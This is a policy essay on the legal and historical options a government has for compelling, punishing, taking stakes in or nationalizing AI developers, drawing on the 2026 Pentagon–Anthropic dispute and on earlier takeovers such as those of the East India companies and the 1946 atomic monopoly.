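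The Defense Production Act would work best if the military only needed more of a product that a developer already sells. The government could demand priority on the developer's chips, ahead of businesses. It can also use the act to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump later revoked that requirement.

Removing Anthropic's two restrictions would have been harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a firm may usually reject a priority order from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, since the commercial version was even stricter. The government would have answered that "terms of sale" means price and delivery, and that a supplier cannot use them to decide how the country fights. Either reading is possible.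 A victory would mainly have given the Pentagon legal permission to ignore the restrictions, because Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the copies in use.

The act is weakest if the government wants a model that the developer has never made, such as a version of Claude retrained to refuse nothing. The same rules let a firm reject an order for an item it does not supply. The developer could also argue that a model's answers express its views and that the government may not dictate them. Even if the government won in court, it would depend on unwilling engineers, who could resign or do the work badly in ways that would be hard to detect. The penalties for willful refusal, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, would matter more to individual executives than to the company.

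The act does not let the government take the weights and do the retraining itself. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

### Veto or terms of sale?

The government's case starts with accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them, whereas Anthropic is unelected. A supplier's restrictions could also interfere with military operations. Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for the company to answer. And if one supplier may set such terms, so may the makers of chips, radios and fuel, and the military would have to reconcile every supplier's terms before each operation.

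Anthropic argues that sellers routinely limit how customers may use a product, especially when the seller knows how it fails. The company had tested Claude and thought it would make mistakes that killed people. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the main American restriction on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

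A seller's terms amount to a veto when the buyer has no alternative. In February 2026 the Pentagon had at least three other suppliers, so Anthropic had the better case. That case was less clear by April, because Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and the National Security Agency apparently could not get equal hacking ability elsewhere. If a single company held the only model that could break an enemy's codes in wartime, the government's argument would be very strong.

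Even then it would justify taking control of the capability, not punishing its owner. Just Security similarly argues that courts have good reason to defer to the Pentagon if it decides that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but less reason if it uses a security label to punish a company for what it said. A Lawfare commentary points out that the government can stop dealing with a vendor under ordinary procurement law and does not need extraordinary powers.

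### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Changed the firm's conduct? | Before serious harm? | Activity moved? | State kept the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second suppliers | Little so far | Yes, if the state pays early | To domestic rivals | Yes, if the second supplier works |
| Contract terms | Probably, for Starlink's military service | No, after the outages of 2022 | No | Yes |
| Compulsion | No, the threat failed | Yes | No | Untested |
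| Punishment | No, Anthropic kept both restrictions | Yes | To domestic rivals | Only in part |

A second supplier does not need to change the first one's behavior, since its purpose is to make refusal harmless. It is also the remedy that Marcuzzi and Terzi consider most realistic, because the government can reduce its dependence without weakening its champion. The price can be high. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned military launches among three companies:

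| Company | Launches | Total | Average per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $210 million |
| United Launch Alliance | 19 | $5.4 billion | $280 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $340 million |

At SpaceX's average price, the other 26 launches would have cost about $2 billion less, although the missions differ and the comparison is rough. Starliner shows that a government can pay for a backup for ten years and still not have one when it needs it. In AI, governments have second suppliers at almost no extra cost because several companies were already competing for the same customers. That will last only as long as no developer gets far ahead.

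Smaller countries cannot each afford to maintain a backup for SpaceX. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest that America's partners in space could buy launches together to keep at least one alternative in business, but they doubt that the partners currently trust each other enough.

Contract terms work best when the government negotiates them before it depends on the supplier. A satellite contract can specify where the service must work, how much warning the company must give before ending it, and who decides in an emergency. Starshield goes further by giving the customer some control. An AI developer could similarly promise to keep a model available for a fixed period after a dispute. Ukraine had no such guarantee in September 2022. The Pentagon was in a much better position with Claude because the copies it already had would have kept working. But a company can still break a contract, and a court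 may take months to enforce it.

Compulsion suits a firm that can do the work but puts other customers first. Anthropic objected to the work itself and did not give in to Hegseth's threat. Such threats also weaken the government's later arguments, as Lin's ruling shows, because officials cannot easily claim that a supplier is both indispensable and dangerous.

Punishing the firm did the most damage and achieved the least. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon began removing a model that Hegseth had praised a week earlier. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but it did not change its terms.

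The main purpose may have been to influence other companies. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. That fear could make developers more compliant or persuade some not to sell to the military at all. The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens the threat to developers negotiating with the Pentagon. If Anthropic reads the ruling correctly, a future secretary can blacklist an American supplier without evidence that the company is hostile.

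## Nationalization and its partial forms

Threats and blacklists leave a company in private hands. A government that needs a firm's capability but does not trust its owners can also take the firm over, in whole or in part. The word "nationalization" covers several ways of doing this:

| Form | Who owns the firm | Who decides | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The state | Officials, often through the old managers | The state; the old owners get what a court awards them |
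| Purchase | The state | Officials | The old owners get a price, the state gets later profits |
| State monopoly | The state, for a whole field | A public agency, often through contractors | The state; contractors earn fees |
| Minority shareholding | Mostly private investors | Managers, unless the state's shares carry special rights | All shareholders, including the state |
| Soft nationalization | Private investors | Managers, within limits that officials set | Private investors |

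A seizure can be temporary. In December 1917 the US government took control of the railroads for the war effort, paid the owners rent, and returned the lines in 1920. A state monopoly goes further than a purchase because it also bans new competitors.

### How three chartered companies ended

The Dutch East India Company went bankrupt before the state took it over. It lost ships and trade in a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784, paid its last dividend in 1782, and then depended on loans. In 1795 French troops and Dutch revolutionaries overthrew the old government, and the following year a state committee replaced the directors. The constitution of 1798 gave the state all the Company's possessions and all its debts, which came to well over 100 million guilders. The lenders therefore had a claim on the state, while shareholders got little or nothing.

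Most of the Company's officials and soldiers in Java stayed at their posts when the state took over. It inherited a smaller empire than the Company had held, because Britain had used the war with France to occupy the Cape, Ceylon and Malacca.

The English company lost India because its own army rebelled. In May 1857 Indian soldiers rose at Meerut, near Delhi, and the revolt spread across northern India. British forces needed more than a year to defeat it. Ministers had supervised the company's government of India through the Board of Control since 1784, but Parliament blamed the company and transferred its territories to the Crown in August 1858. A secretary of state with a council of fifteen replaced the directors and the Board of Control. The directors chose seven of the council's first members. The governor-general, Lord Canning, stayed in office with the extra title of viceroy, and the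 company's civil servants kept their jobs.

The East India Company's shareholders kept the 10.5 percent dividend that Parliament had promised them in 1833. It came to £630,000 a year on £6 million of stock, and Indian taxpayers went on paying it. In 1874 the government redeemed the stock at £200 for every £100, or £12 million in all, and the Company dissolved.

The Company's army was harder to transfer than its shares. The government moved the roughly 15,000 European soldiers into the Queen's service without asking them or paying the usual enlistment bounty. Their widespread protests became known as the White Mutiny. The government then offered discharges, and about 10,000 men went home. It also raised the ratio of British to Indian troops and kept most of the artillery in British hands.

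George Goldie's Royal Niger Company received a charter in 1886 to govern much of what is now Nigeria. The charter forbade a trade monopoly, but the company used duties and license fees to keep out other traders, including the merchants of Brass in the Niger delta. In 1895 the Brass merchants attacked the company's depot at Akassa, and a British naval force burned their towns in retaliation. The British government took over on January 1, 1900, mainly because the company could not hold its borders against French troops.

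Britain paid the Niger company £865,000 and promised it half the mining royalties from part of the territory for 99 years. The company gave up governing and kept its trading business. Its soldiers joined the West African Frontier Force under Frederick Lugard, who had once led an expedition for the company and now governed Northern Nigeria for the Crown.

### What changed after the takeovers

Nationalization did end some abuses. The Niger company lost the power to tax its competitors, and the Crown promised to stop annexing the states of Indian princes. Ministers could also no longer blame a company for what happened in India, since a cabinet member now answered for India in Parliament.

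Other abuses passed to the state. The Company had run a monopoly on Bengal opium for export to China, and the Crown continued it into the twentieth century. In the famine of 1876–78, which killed at least five million people, the viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to interfere with the grain trade, and India went on exporting wheat. The government then wrote rules for famine relief, which the Company had never had, but millions more died in the famines of the late 1890s. In Northern Nigeria, Lugard conquered the Sokoto Caliphate within three years, which the Royal Niger Company had never been strong enough to do.

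The Dutch state arguably treated Java worse than the Dutch East India Company had. From 1830 it made villages grow coffee, sugar and indigo for export and paid them fixed low prices. Parts of central Java starved in the 1840s, and by the 1850s the system supplied roughly a third of the Dutch government's revenue.

All three takeovers came after serious harm. They changed who gave the orders, but the new rulers kept most of the old staff and still wanted revenue from people who could not vote them out. The states kept the armies and the territory, which could not move elsewhere, and took on the full cost of defending them.

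### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The American government nationalized atomic energy before a private industry existed. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $2 billion of public money, so the government already owned the plants and had almost nobody to buy out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the plants to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. With minor exceptions, only the Commission could own material fit for a chain reaction or the plants that made it. The act also banned patents on atomic weapons and made information about the weapons and how to produce their material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government.

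Congress wanted to keep the bomb from foreign powers and private owners, and most members also wanted civilians rather than generals to control it. Contractors still did much of the work, but they did not own what they made. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

By 1954 the government's monopoly was hindering the development of nuclear power. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and President Dwight Eisenhower had promised to share peaceful atomic technology with the world, but American utilities could not legally own a reactor. Many Republicans also disliked the prospect of the government selling electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and own reactors under license. The government owned the fuel until 1964 and still has a monopoly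 on nuclear weapons.

Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants even when they could get licenses, because insurers would not cover a large accident. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money per accident. It later made a similar arrangement for rockets.

The monopoly was in place before any American firm could own a bomb, and it kept firms from owning one, but it did not stop other countries from building their own. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos while the army ran it. The 1946 act also cut off Britain, a partner in the wartime project, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

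### Legal limits on seizure in the United States

An American president cannot nationalize a company on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him this power.

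Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been the most influential. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947, so Truman's claim to power fell into the weakest category.

A president who seized an AI developer would probably be in a similar position, since Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act, which is still in force, comes closer to authorizing a seizure. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. The law existed in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. Congress wrote the law with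 factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a data center counts as a plant and whether a model without its restrictions is a product that the developer has refused to deliver.

Congress could authorize a seizure with a new law, but the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay "just compensation" for taking private property for public use, which usually means the market price. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values OpenAI at $852 billion and 5 percent of Anthropic at $48.25 billion, which makes all of Anthropic worth $965 billion. At those prices, the two companies would have cost about $1.8 trillion, roughly a third of annual federal revenue.

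Copying a model's weights would cost the government less than buying the company, but it might still have to compensate the developer. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The developer's loss might be small if the government kept its copy secret, because the developer could still sell access to the original, but it could lose most of the model's value if the government gave the copy to a competitor.

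### Proposals and forecasts for AI developers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. He thought no startup could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that a technology decisive in war belonged under the military chain of command. He did not expect the government to seize the leading companies by force. He thought they might join more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does, and that their best researchers would move to a secure site.

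Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but as of December 2026 the US government has announced no such project. He was right that the security agencies would want the models and would try to influence research. He expected more cooperation than Anthropic has given the government.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, answered him that summer. They thought a single government project was unlikely, because private investors had put more than a trillion dollars into the industry and companies such as Google had built AI into everything they sold. They instead predicted "soft nationalization", in which the government would gradually add controls as its security worries grew. These would include oversight of daily operations, vetting of customers and staff, rules on secrecy, limits on computing and perhaps shareholdings. The government would take ownership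 only as a last resort, since it could get the control it wanted by other means.

Their forecast has held up better so far. Over about six months in 2026, officials used an export order, a blacklist, a voluntary testing program and private requests to influence developers without buying any of them. But Cheng and Katzke's reasons apply to a government with ordinary security concerns. If officials believed one company was about to build something that could overpower the state, the effect on Google's share price would not deter them for long.

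The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes how one form could lead to another. The government first demands information, then makes some training and releases depend on its permission, and then draws the developers into classified work with guaranteed access to chips and power. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis comes. The article lists four possible triggers:

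- a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities;
- a major advance that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on the models;
- a Chinese breakthrough.

On this account, the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was mainly about who had the authority to decide on a release, and secondarily about ownership. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

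China has less need to seize its developers because it can direct them through data rules, model registration, allocation of computing and party channels. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and says a Chinese developer could lose its best researchers in an outright takeover.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the writer Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the state to confiscate AI companies. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty, to be settled in the people's favor. He argues that the companies' own staff have shown why the companies cannot keep it. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than ten percent, yet continues to build it. When a reader pointed out that France had paid large sums for its nationalizations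 of the 1980s, Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing. He names the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation.

The moral argument has some force, because people do not usually let a private owner put everyone's life at a ten percent risk, even if he clearly owns the property. But Ackerman's plan could not rely on the act, which no longer lets the government take property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids confiscation without payment. The plan would need either a constitutional amendment or a law that took the shares in some other way, such as a tax.

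In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes nearly the opposite. He would leave AGI to one or more private companies whose shares people and governments all over the world could buy. In his version for the United States, the government could still block unsafe products, stop training until a company met safety standards, and vet its staff. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The company would make nationalization as difficult as possible, for example by spreading its data centers over several countries. Rival powers such as China could invest too, which might make them less eager to race to build AGI.

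Bostrom also argues that wide private ownership is fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2 percent of the world's people. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for the world's stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

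The comparison is better for income than for influence. A nurse and a billionaire each have one vote in American elections, but the billionaire may have a million times as many votes as the nurse in a company. Bostrom assumes that AI shares would be distributed like shares in general, but founders and early investors own much of these companies. His guarantees against nationalization would also make it harder to seize a company that has become dangerous, a drawback he partly accepts.

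In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer rejects every form of state ownership. He classes government shareholdings and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalization and full ownership as "hard". He argues that both make officials choose which firms and technical approaches to support, whereas competition shows which ones work. He prefers to address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

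In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private firms because it expected them to build power stations faster than the Atomic Energy Commission would, which partly supports Thierer. But he treats AI as one product. Competition is a good way to find out which coding assistant people prefer, but not to decide who should hold a method for breaking the world's encryption. Congress made a similar distinction within nuclear technology when it licensed private reactors but kept nuclear weapons under government control.

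### Would the state be safer, more accountable or better staffed?

Advocates of a takeover usually assume that the state would develop AI more safely. A national project would end the race between American developers, which each developer cites as a reason not to slow down. The government also has secure buildings, counterintelligence officers and the power to prosecute leakers. But in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Within weeks somebody used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals.

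A public agency can also be careless with a technology it both owns and regulates. In December 1949, the Hanford plant deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment, and people downwind did not learn of it until the 1980s. No outside inspector could have stopped the release, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plant, inspected itself. A single national AI project might also speed up the race with China, whose leaders would see it as preparation for war.

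In principle a government is more accountable than a company, since voters can replace it, but secrecy weakens this advantage. Bostrom points out that only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Bostrom adds that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military force, and so help whoever controlled it stay in power.

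Public ownership would also remove a check that exists today, which is a private developer's ability to disagree with the government openly. Anthropic publicly refused to drop its two limits on military use, and the dispute went to court. Officials in a national project could have removed the limits with an internal memo, and Americans might never have heard about it. The public learns more when the developer and the government are separate organizations than when one organization keeps its disagreements classified, though this does not make Anthropic a good guardian of the public interest.

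The premise about talent is the weakest. Most federal salaries stop just short of $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers earn many times that. The government could get around the limit by hiring a contractor to run its laboratory, as it did at Los Alamos. Researchers might still object to military secrecy, and many are foreigners who would struggle to get a security clearance. A government that took the weights and data centers by law still could not make researchers stay, as Britain found when two thirds of the Company's European soldiers went home from India. Without the researchers, the government's model would be several months out of date by the end of the year.

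### The talks of 2026 on government stakes

The American government has moved furthest toward minority shareholding. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting public grants into shares at $20.47 each. In May 2026 it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2 billion, again in return for shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that Congress had often intended such money to be given without taking an ownership stake.

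OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in AI to the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund". On June 5 President Trump confirmed that talks were under way. According to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that let Americans benefit from the industry's profits. Trump also mentioned Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Some of the leading companies had not expected this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

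*Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the government taking stakes. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one.

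On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more drastic plan, with no official cosponsors. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI divisions. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and block decisions they thought harmful. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

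David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the plan, as Ma reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). The blog post *Wind of change* objects that a forced transfer of half a company's stock violates the Fifth Amendment. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking, but they might scrutinize more closely one that took half the stock of only a handful of companies. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide certain direct taxes among the states by population, and a tax on owning shares could be one of them.

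On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, worth $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. No other developer had indicated it would join, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Six days before the report, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

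The offer was poorly received. Investors told reporters that it looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Sanders had already told Altman that a voluntary "5 per cent of our profits" would amount to buying off the public, The Next Web (2026) reported. Congress would probably have to approve any deal, and would at least have to create the fund, according to the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank. The accord that Trump signed with several developers in September dealt with audits and internal controls.

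### Income without control

A government that buys shares in a company receives a share of any dividends, but has only as much control as its votes give it. In 1875 Britain bought about 44 percent of the Suez Canal Company for £4 million. The investment was very profitable, but the company's statutes allowed no shareholder more than ten votes, so Britain had little say in how the French managers ran the canal. It gained control of the canal in 1882 by occupying Egypt.

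Bostrom's paper illustrates how far a modern company can separate ownership from control. One class of shares might carry one vote each and another 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent. A government with 5 percent of the ordinary shares in such a company would have less than 5 percent of the votes. Even with one vote per share, the other owners could still outvote it.

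The Intel stake was designed to work this way. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Its shares had gained nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios, but they do not let officials tell Intel what to build. The government has the reverse arrangement with U.S. Steel, which gave it a "golden share" in 2025 to win approval for a merger with a Japanese company. That share pays no dividend, but it lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions.

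A golden share would be more useful than 5 percent of the stock to a government that worries about how developers use their models, because it could carry a veto over publishing weights, selling to certain foreign buyers or moving the company abroad. Officials would still have to know what to veto, and an owner's veto lacks the published criteria and rights of appeal that a licensing law can provide.

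Even the income from AI shares is uncertain. Mueller quotes Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who expects no normal dividends from AI developers "for a very long time" because they spend what they earn. To pay each American $1,000 a year in the meantime, Sanders's fund would have to sell shares, and it would lose the votes attached to them, which were supposed to give it control over the companies.

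### The regulator as shareholder

A regulator that owns part of a company profits from decisions that help the company. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI and releasing a new model would raise the company's value by a tenth, approving the release would add about $4.3 billion to the public's holding. The government might still block a dangerous model, but it would have a financial reason to hope the model passed its safety tests.

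A stake in only one developer would also give the government a reason to favor that developer over the others. In June 2026 Lutnick signed the export order against Anthropic's models, and he reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. He has negotiated several of the government's shareholdings. If the fund he preferred had already owned part of OpenAI, Anthropic could reasonably have asked whether the order was meant to protect that investment rather than the country.

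Altman's proposal of equal government stakes in every developer would address favoritism among developers, but not favoritism toward the industry as a whole. A government that owned 5 percent of each developer would lose money whenever competition lowered prices or a court made a developer pay damages. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict even without owning shares, because it had to promote the nuclear power industry as well as regulate it. In 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

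Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also suggests separating ownership from regulation. An independent fund would hold the shares, with few or no votes, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in managing them. The companies would get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or bankruptcy. Kalash thinks a small public stake on these terms could make the companies more legitimate. The separation would remove most of the temptation for individual officials. But a fund without votes gives the public no control over what the developers do, so the state would need its other instruments as much as before.

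Even with the fund, voters and legislators would still be tempted to put income ahead of oversight. From 1767 the East India Company paid £400,000 a year, which gave Parliament a reason not to interfere in Bengal, even though the money went only to the Treasury. A yearly AI dividend would go to every household, so a senator who proposed delaying a profitable model for safety reasons would have to explain to constituents why their checks would be smaller.
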